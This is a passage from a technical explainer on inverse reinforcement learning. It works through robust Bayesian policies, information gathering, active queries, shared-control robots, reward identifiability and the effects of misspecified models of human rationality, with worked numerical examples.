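Brown and colleagues find the policy by optimizing u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The return under each sampled reward is linear in u, and so are the constraints from the transition probabilities, so a standard linear program can find the best u. Dividing u(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s then gives the policy. With thousands of states, the computation took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

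The best policy may be random. If one action returns 10 under reward A and 0 under reward B, and another returns 0 under A and 10 under B, choosing between them by coin toss has an expected return of 5 under either reward. Over many attempts the agent averages about 5, but on any single attempt it has an even chance of getting 0.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on deciding when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Not replacing them had a low average cost, but the risk of a very large cost grew as the machine aged. The policy that was optimal for the mean reward never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest of the machine's four states and sometimes did so in the middle two. With intermediate values of λ, the average return was slightly lower but the return in the tail was much better.

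In the second test, a single demonstration crossed a grid on white cells and avoided red ones. It didn't show what to do in a corner where the shortest way out crossed red cells. The policy for the mean reward took that route. A fully cautious policy also crossed one red cell, because some of the sampled rewards penalized white cells too, which made a long detour risky.

Brown and colleagues also tried subtracting the demonstrator's return under the same reward from the policy's return. After this change, a reward that gives every route a low return no longer dominates the tail, and the fully cautious policy avoided red altogether.

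Both versions of BROIL did better across the posterior than maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method. The comparison favoured BROIL, though, because it scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL had used to optimise its own.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movements and unknown transition probabilities. At each training step, the algorithm evaluates the current policy under every sampled reward and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, rewards in the tail count six times as much as the others.

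They tested it on a simulated robot that collected rubbish and a simulated arm that reached for a target. In both cases the learner inferred a posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations.

| Planning for | Rubbish collected | Steps in the forbidden area | Arm: steps in an unfamiliar area | Arm: steps at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
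| The mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| The mean and the tail | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The arm shows the benefit of caution most clearly. No demonstration had entered the unfamiliar area, so its reward could have been anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. The mean reward happened to be positive, so the agent that planned using the mean often entered the area.

The result for rubbish is harder to interpret because imperfect training probably explains part of the gap. The mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting rubbish and to staying in the permitted area, where all the rubbish was, so a perfect planner would have done both. Javed and colleagues also found that training could become unstable when λ was close to 0.

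A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract two standard deviations from the mean reward. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that does this goes around a square whose reward is unknown.

### When is information worth its cost?

The agent may be able to find out more before it commits. If it could learn for certain whether A or B is true, it would act boldly under A and cautiously under B, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. This is 5.3 more than it gets by acting boldly straight away, so learning first is worthwhile if doing so lowers the average by less than 5.3. For an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 4.1.

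As on Frozen Lake, demonstrations may not show how to gather information that the expert already has. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classic puzzle in which one of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the gold is and opens that door. A learner that copies the expert's overall behaviour opens a door at random and averages −45, ignoring discounting. If listening at the doors has a reward of −1 and always reveals where the tiger is, a learner that listens first gets 9.

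A learner using posterior sampling would never listen, so it needs a Bayes-optimal policy instead. This policy maximises the average return over all possible contexts, and each action can depend on everything the learner has observed so far. With this policy, the learner listens only when the expected improvement in its later choices adds more return than listening takes away.

Suppose listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent listens until it has heard the tiger enough more times behind one door than the other, then opens the door with fewer tiger noises.

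| Cost of listening once | Lead required | Average number of times it listens | Chance of finding the gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.7 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 85.0% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The right behaviour depends on the cost of listening, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about this cost because the expert never listens. Vuorio and colleagues therefore ask the user for a prior on it. Their method has three steps:

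1. Infer a posterior over the reward from the demonstrations, allowing each expert to have a different hidden context. The method uses the Boltzmann-rational likelihood and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian around its peak.
2. Rescale the rewards to a chosen range. In each state that the user has marked for exploration, replace the reward with k times the largest possible reward, where k has its own prior.
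3. Compute the Bayes-optimal policy for these rewards and the known distribution of contexts.

If the largest reward is 10, a reward of −1 for listening corresponds to k = −0.1. The learner never observes rewards, so it cannot revise its beliefs about them while acting. It can therefore plan for the mean reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result, and only the mean of the prior on k affects the policy. The method accounts for uncertainty about the context but is not cautious about uncertainty in the reward.

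In the tiger problem, learners with a higher average k listened more and found the gold more often, but at k = 1 they listened forever. A larger maze with image observations gave similar results. With a suitable k, the learner did about as well as one with a hand-written reward, while a learner without the prior chose its first door at random.

A separate experiment tested whether a learner could infer hidden contexts. In 90 per cent of tasks, the experts had to take a route with a small penalty because the better route was unavailable. A learner that inferred the context did as well as one that had the true rewards, while a learner that ignored the context got the experts' preferences wrong and earned less.

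Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know in advance which states are suitable for exploration. The choice of k also largely determines how well the learner does. The experiments gave the learner the correct rule for updating its beliefs about the context, a rule it would usually have to learn.

### Choosing what to ask the expert

If the expert is available, the learner can ask for a demonstration from a particular starting state. A demonstration's expected information gain about an unknown quantity, such as the reward, is the mutual information between the two. This learner can choose any situation to ask about in advance, whereas an imitator that asks for help does so when its hypotheses disagree about its next action.

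In the commuter example, the commuter minds either time or distance, with even odds and β = 1. Seeing one choice at home gives an expected information gain of 0.09 nats. Seeing one choice at the junction gives 0.18, because the two hypotheses differ more there, and seeing a whole trip from home gives 0.21. The earlier rule, which scores states by the entropy of the expert's possible action probabilities, rated home and the junction equally.

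Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that other rules for choosing what to ask the expert can fail badly. Under one such rule, the agent requests trajectories on which the expert's next actions are hardest to predict. In a grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave, every action there is equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses at random. An agent following the rule therefore asks about the jail every time and learns nothing.

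Under another rule, ActiveVaR, the learner asks about the starting state from which its current policy might lose most. But the mistake that causes the loss may come much later in the trajectory, where a question would be more informative.

Bajgar and colleagues propose two versions of information gain. Reward-EIG measures the information gained about the reward. PAC-EIG (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measures the information gained about whether the learner's policy is good enough. A policy is good enough if the posterior probability that its regret reaches ε is at most δ.

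PAC-EIG measures how much information a new demonstration is expected to give about whether each alternative action in each state is no better than the policy's choice, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, or better by more. If no alternative is better by more than (1 − γ)ε, the discounted losses add up to at most ε. The learner estimates the information gain by sampling Q-values from the posterior and simulating the demonstrations that an expert with those Q-values would give.

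This measure ignores details that do not affect the learner's decisions. If an action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1, the first action is better either way.

The guarantee assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with known β. As long as no policy meets the standard, some state exists where one more demonstration has an expected gain of at least

δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S|),

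for |S| states and |A| actions. The learner starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so dividing that amount by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of demonstrations. This was the first such guarantee for choosing demonstrations from an imperfect expert.

The bound is far too loose for planning an experiment. With 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

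The experiments needed far fewer. In the grid with the jail, both new methods found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. On random 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, the best method met the standard with ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 single-action answers, and its true regret was zero.

That method was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR. On 8-by-8 grids where every starting state was equally likely, the new methods beat most of the older rules, but ActiveVaR roughly matched them. The advantage therefore seems largest when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task.

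### Predicting where a driver is going

Sometimes we know what people generally prefer but not where a particular person is heading. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, use the path model to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. For a driver who has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(destination g | route so far) ∝ P(g) × Z_g(B) / Z_g(A),

where Z_g(s) is the number that the backward pass assigns to state s when the trip ends at g. The reward collected between A and B is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The ratio is small when the route so far would be a detour on the way to g. If each destination has one clearly best route, a detour that costs d units of reward divides that destination's odds by about e^d.

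Suppose the commuter who minds time is equally likely to be going to work or to a friend's house. The friend's house is four minutes away by a direct road and eight through the junction. The commuter heads for the junction 88 per cent of the time when going to work and 2 per cent of the time when visiting the friend. If the commuter heads for the junction, the probability that the destination is work is therefore 98 per cent.

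Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 1,881 trips from the Pittsburgh taxi data that were held out of training. The model's input did not include how much of each trip remained. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and actual destinations. Predestination is an earlier method that assumes drivers take efficient paths across a grid, and the table shows its results for a 40-by-40 grid.

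| Method | 10% of trip seen | 40% seen | 90% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path model, most probable destination | 11.18 | 6.63 | 3.13 |
| Path model, average of possible destinations | 6.70 | 5.01 | 3.32 |
| Predestination, average | 7.74 | 5.77 | 3.79 |

Early in a trip, averaging over the possible destinations gives the path model 40 per cent less error than choosing the most probable one, because even the most probable destination may be unlikely. By the end, choosing the most probable destination is slightly more accurate. But an average is not always useful. If the driver is going to either the airport or the university, the midpoint between them gives a moderate error in both cases but doesn't help the agent choose which traffic warnings to show.

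When the destination was known, the model predicted 93.2 per cent of 55,725 turns correctly, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best model based on past turns. Without information about traffic and the time of day, the first model still predicted 91.0 per cent correctly.

### Sharing control with a person

The same inference can help someone steering a robot arm with a joystick. In the usual approach, the robot predicts the person's most likely goal and blends its own movement towards that goal with the person's input. It gives little or no help while it is unsure of the goal.

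Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, help with all the possible goals at once. Their robot uses maximum-entropy IRL to compute a belief b(g) over goals, then moves so as to reduce

Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a),

where Q_g(x, a) is here the expected remaining cost of taking action a in position x if the goal is g. If a cup and a block are both in front of the hand, moving forward helps in either case, even when the robot cannot tell which one the person wants.

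This calculation assumes that the goal will become known one step later, so the robot never moves just to gain information. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable because the person keeps providing input anyway. They also update the belief about the goal using only the person's input, not the arm's movement. Otherwise the robot would move towards its best guess and then treat that movement as evidence for the guess.

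Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up three objects. They finished faster and with less input using the new system, in which the robot helped with all the goals, but they tended to prefer the simpler one. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the simpler system) to 7 (prefer the new one), with 4 as neutral. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some people will give up speed to feel in control.

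Robots that move around people can use these forecasts too. Javdani and colleagues describe a 2009 system that predicts where a pedestrian is likely to be at each moment and plans a path to avoid those places. They also describe a 2012 planner that considered every destination a pedestrian might have, and avoided people better than one that considered only the most likely destination. If a pedestrian has a 60 per cent chance of turning left, a robot that plans only for a left turn may be in the way the other 40 per cent of the time.

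Recent work on shared control supports using the whole belief about the user's goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains goal inference and assistance together and gives the assistance policy the probability of every goal. The benefit was largest in complex scenes where the goal was ambiguous.

All of these methods need a list of possible goals, and the true goal may not be on it. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, have a language model keep proposing new goals, such as "open the oven", as the scene changes. The robot then updates the probability of each goal by how closely the person's joystick movement matches the movement that would achieve it:

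P(movement | goal) ∝ exp(β × (cosine similarity + 1)).

The robot starts helping once a goal's probability passes 80 per cent. Even then, its movement gets only 10 per cent of the weight when blended with the person's, so the person can easily override it. If the person's movement points away from what every proposed goal requires, the robot stops helping. *GUIDER* (2026) describes earlier work in which the robot similarly returns control when no intention in its model explains the person's actions.

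Fu and colleagues also cap each goal's probability at 95 per cent to prevent overconfidence. The cap helps because each update uses the average input over the last second, so successive updates recount much of the same movement.

In a study with 12 participants, the method was faster and more successful on familiar tasks than two other recent assistance systems, and 11 preferred it to all the alternatives, including steering without help. On unfamiliar tasks, it started with no stored skills, so people had to steer throughout the first attempt. By the third attempt they succeeded every time, compared with about 67 per cent of the time with one of the other systems. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for steering without help, but people spent less of that time at the controls.

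## What goes wrong when the reward is not identifiable or the expert model is false?

In the commute example, rewards that fit the old record equally well led to different choices when a new road opened. This ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. If the learner also has a false model of how the expert chooses, the true reward may not be among the rewards that seem to fit.

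### Any value function will do

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find all the rewards that explain a given policy when the expert maximises reward plus λ times entropy. The soft Bellman recursion is the case λ = 1. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π the expert's policy and v the expert's soft value function:

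r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

This is the soft Bellman recursion rearranged. v stays free because the policy has fewer independent numbers than the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state.

Suppose a person moves between two islands, A and B. Each day they toss a coin to decide whether to stay or take the ferry to the other island. The table gives three of the rewards that explain this behaviour, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and v(A) = 0.

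| v(B) | Stay on A | Ferry from A | Stay on B | Ferry from B | Chance of taking the ferry from B if it becomes a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.69 | −2.49 | −0.49 | 1.31 | 86% |
| −2 | −0.69 | 1.11 | −0.89 | −2.69 | 14% |

When v(B) = 2, the ferry from B has a higher immediate reward than staying, but it takes the person away from the more valuable island, and the two effects cancel. If the ferry from B becomes a round trip that returns to B the same day, both choices on B lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter, and the three forecasts in the last column differ. No amount of data from before the change can show which forecast is right.

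*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. With fixed transition probabilities, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping (the adjustment by v in the formula above) and any change to the rewards of states and actions that the expert never reaches.

### What a second environment adds

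Watching the person after the ferry changes would reveal the difference between v(A) and v(B). If they take the round trip on 86 per cent of days, the log odds of taking it are 1.8. By the formula, the log odds equal 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)), so v(B) is 2 higher than v(A). Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it doesn't affect behaviour.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if the pair is "value-distinguishing", meaning that whenever adjusting the reward by a function w in one environment has the same effect as adjusting it by a function w̃ in the other, at least one of these functions is constant. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or only in the discount factor.

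In one experiment, the learner knew the expert's policy exactly on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given the expert's policy for only one discount factor, 0.95, the learner reproduced it almost perfectly from six different starting points but got the rewards wrong. When it also had the expert's policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

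In practice, the two environments also have to differ enough to change the person's choices noticeably. If the ferry from B returned to B on only 1 per cent of trips, a person with v(B) = 2 would take it 50.25 per cent of the time instead of 50. An observer would need over 100,000 choices to detect the difference reliably. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little they magnify small errors in the data.

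### Assumptions about the form of the reward

A learner with only one environment can narrow down the rewards by assuming something about their form. For example, if the reward depends only on which island the person is on, and not on whether they take the ferry, then v(B) has to be 0. But if the assumption is false, the data may not reveal it. A person who enjoys the ferry ride from B, as in the second row of the table, also tosses a coin each day, so the data would fit the assumption perfectly.

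A deadline can also help identify the reward. Suppose the task ends on a known day with a known final reward, and the other rewards stay the same throughout. Behaviour changes as the end approaches because there is less future to consider, and on the last day the person's choice depends only on the immediate and final rewards. Under suitable conditions on the transitions, these changes in behaviour determine the reward up to a constant.

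The problem is harder if the reward can change from day to day, because v can then differ at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider two kinds of prior knowledge for this case. One is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain, and then starts a new stretch. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes, and the running time is polynomial.

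The other is that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard, so the method solves an easier convex problem instead. In several gridworlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. However, several rewards may still share the smallest number of changes, and the method would give wrong results for an expert whose wishes really do change often.

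### Preferences or poor planning?

All of these results assume that we know how the expert turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward can then explain any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward.

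For a commuter who always takes the motorway route, all of these explanations fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Saving time | Chooses well |
| Wasting time | Chooses as badly as possible |
| Zero everywhere | Always takes the motorway route |
| 1 for doing what this commuter does | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for doing what this commuter does | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

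More environments don't help here. A commuter who wants to waste time and always fails will go on saving time in every city.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three explanations in the table are close to this minimum because they can be written as the policy plus a few lines of code. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so "wasting time" is about as simple as "saving time".

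They also conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the learner has no other information, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

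Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a 2019 reply, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that the argument proves too much, because a parallel argument would show that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. The shortest program for a person's policy might also turn out to work by computing their actual reward and planner. The sensible account would then be as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still not single it out.

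The result also depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They count two explanations as about equally simple if their lengths differ by at most a constant. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024, so in some languages simplicity would favour the right explanation. But we cannot learn which language to use by observing behaviour.

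They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. Bayesian IRL makes one such assumption by requiring β to be positive, which rules out the commuter who tries to waste time. Another approach gives people tasks with a known reward and uses the results to learn how they plan. This works if they plan the same way when pursuing their own aims.

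### Which errors in the expert model are harmless?

Some false models of the expert still lead to the true reward or an equivalent one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which models do so when the learner has unlimited data. Under its stricter standard, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Under its weaker standard, they only need to have the same optimal policies.

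| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the order of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong β | Any true expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximises causal entropy | Wrong weight on entropy | Wrong weight, and others with no simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

Suppose an expert picks the faster of two roads 90 per cent of the time, whether the slower one takes an extra minute or an extra hour. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the same reward gap, ln 9 divided by β, in both cases. It will choose the right road each time, but treat an hour's delay as no worse than a minute's.

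Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities meet neither standard. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even small errors of this kind can lead to dissimilar rewards, contrary to what the 2022 paper presumed. To compare two rewards, they remove the parts that do not affect the order of policies, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This gives 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transitions can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward, which is an angle of at least 60 degrees between the scaled rewards.

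In the island example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.91 and happens to choose a reward with v(B) = 1,000. This reward fits the coin tosses perfectly. But an agent that plans with the correct factor of 0.9 effectively receives a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for each day that ends on B, so it will avoid B even though the person has no reason to. If v(B) were −1,000, the agent would settle on B instead.

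An error in the transition probabilities does similar damage when the reward depends on outcomes. Suppose the reward is 1,000 for a punctual ferry and −1,000 for a late one. If the model has the ferry late half the time, the expected reward is zero, but if the ferry is actually punctual on 51 per cent of days, the expected reward is 20.

These are worst cases, and both examples need enormous rewards that cancel out. With v(B) = 2, the error in the discount factor adds a penalty of only 0.02 a day. A prior that favours small rewards therefore gives some protection, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. The restricted set has to include the true reward, though, and researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

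Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. If a driver with β = 1 takes one of two roads 50.1 per cent of the time, that road's reward is 0.004 higher than the other's. An estimate of 49.9 per cent would reverse the ranking. Acting on the wrong ranking would lose almost nothing here, but the distance measure does not reflect the size of the loss because it scales all rewards to the same length.

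### Why overestimating β does the most harm

A wrong β is harmless only if the learner has unlimited data and can rescale the reward to compensate. With few observed choices and fixed candidate rewards, as in the commuter example, the posterior depends heavily on β.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why overestimating a person's rationality does more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worse than the best one by d, its likelihood under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), where β is the rationality level the learner assumes. For the driver who minds time, the direct road is worse by 2, so the probability of taking it is 27 per cent if β = 0.5, 1.8 per cent if β = 2, and 0.005 per cent if β = 5. When the learner assumes a high β, a single mistake by the person can therefore almost rule out the true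 reward.

Underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. If the person always chooses optimally, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β, though other rewards may tie with it. A learner whose β is too low is therefore less confident than it could be, but the data do not lower the probability it assigns to the true reward.

They tested this on gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. In a calibration stage, simulated people pursued four known rewards and gave five pieces of feedback on each, and the learner fitted β to the results. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The feedback was either demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or decisions about when to stop a robot. When people were very unreliable, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 and nearly matched the true value.

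Fitting β also helped when the simulated people had some biases that the Boltzmann formula does not describe. It reduced regret for people who cared too little about the future, and for people who judged an experience mostly by its most intense moments. It did not help for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even when fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

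The best kind of feedback also depended on β. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable and less informative when they were not, because a careless person has many more uninformative options when giving a demonstration than when comparing two trajectories.

In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small and relied on people adopting rewards the researchers gave them. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how best to estimate β when that is impractical.

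### Demonstrators who are teaching

The usual likelihood assumes that the expert is simply doing the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, model a teacher who chooses a trajectory j for what an observer will infer from it:

P_showing(j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α.

Here P(R | j) is the posterior of an observer who assumes the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model, and α controls how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. Suppose β = 1 and the observer thinks the commuter is equally likely to care only about time or only about distance. A commuter who cares about distance finds all three routes equally good, but teaching with α = 1 changes how often they choose each one.

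| Route | Just commuting | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway route | 25% | 11% |
| Direct route | 50% | 41% |
| Back-street route | 25% | 48% |

The teacher favours the back streets because they are the strongest evidence that the driver does not care about travel time. A learner that fits reward weights freely and does not account for the teaching could infer that the driver likes local roads.

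In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Teachers, who were told to show a partner where the reward was, took the more revealing path on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task. In the second, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some penalised. Teachers wandered over the safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

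A standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching still learned the rewards better from the teachers. In Ho and colleagues' set-up, only the goal tile could have a positive weight, which helped the algorithm by preventing it from inferring that people circled on a safe tile because they enjoyed it. Without this limit, repeated loops could seriously mislead the algorithm, because the usual likelihood treats every step as a separate choice made for its own reward.

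### Wrong options and false beliefs

A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert was choosing between. Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, address the path model's bias towards routes with several nearly identical versions, such as the back streets around the churchyard. If a driver takes each of the three routes to work a third of the time, but the map has both versions of the back streets, the path model infers a dislike of them of ln 2, or 0.69 units of reward. LESS divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories:

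P(ζ) ∝ exp(β R(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′).

If the two versions have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the other routes, each counts as half a route, and the false dislike disappears. In a user study, LESS explained people's movements better than the Boltzmann model did. LESS requires a good measure of similarity, which depends on the features people notice.

Sometimes the learner assumes the expert had an option that was not available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies such errors and, according to Skalse and Abate, finds that the results can be catastrophic. Suppose the commuter cares about time but drives a van that is not allowed on the motorway. The direct route is then the fastest one available, and with β = 1 the commuter takes it on 88 per cent of days. A learner that assumes the motorway was available concludes that the commuter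 does not care about time, because they repeatedly chose a slower route.

A driver who wrongly believes that the motorway is closed would leave a similar record. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the expert's reward and the expert's beliefs about the transitions together. This adds ways to explain the same behaviour, so they use a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. They found that the learned policies were more robust when this prior favoured accurate beliefs. The optimistic people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations also had false beliefs about the transitions, which may be why no value of β could describe their behaviour well.

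### Growing confident in the wrong answer

More data does not correct a false model. If the expert's choices are independent, each one changes the log posterior odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 by an average of

KL(truth‖hypothesis 2) − KL(truth‖hypothesis 1).

The posterior therefore concentrates on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth in KL divergence, even if none of them is close.

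The KL divergence from the van driver's true behaviour is 0.41 nats per day for the distance hypothesis and 2.00 for the time hypothesis. After ten days, the learner typically gives odds of about 8 million to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion, that the driver minds distance. If the learner knew about the van, the same ten days would typically give odds of 27 to 1 that the driver minds time. A habit can mislead the learner in the same way, because the learner counts each repetition as fresh evidence.

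Assuming a lower β only delays the error. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of distance after ten days, but they reach 8 million to 1 after about 150 days. Cautious planning does not help much by then, because an agent that considers the worst 1 per cent of cases will ignore a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 8 million.

The posterior can even concentrate on an arbitrary answer. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on half of all trips, independently each time, and the learner considers only rates of 40 and 60 per cent, which are equally far from the truth. Over 10,000 trips, the numbers of motorway and other trips will typically differ by about 100 by chance. This gives odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, in favour of one rate, and a different 10,000 trips could just as easily favour the other.

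Posterior odds cannot reveal the problem because they only compare the hypotheses with each other, but we can detect it by comparing the forecasts with the record. Under the distance hypothesis, the van driver should take the motorway on a quarter of days, so the chance of seeing no motorway trips in 30 days is about 1 in 5,600.
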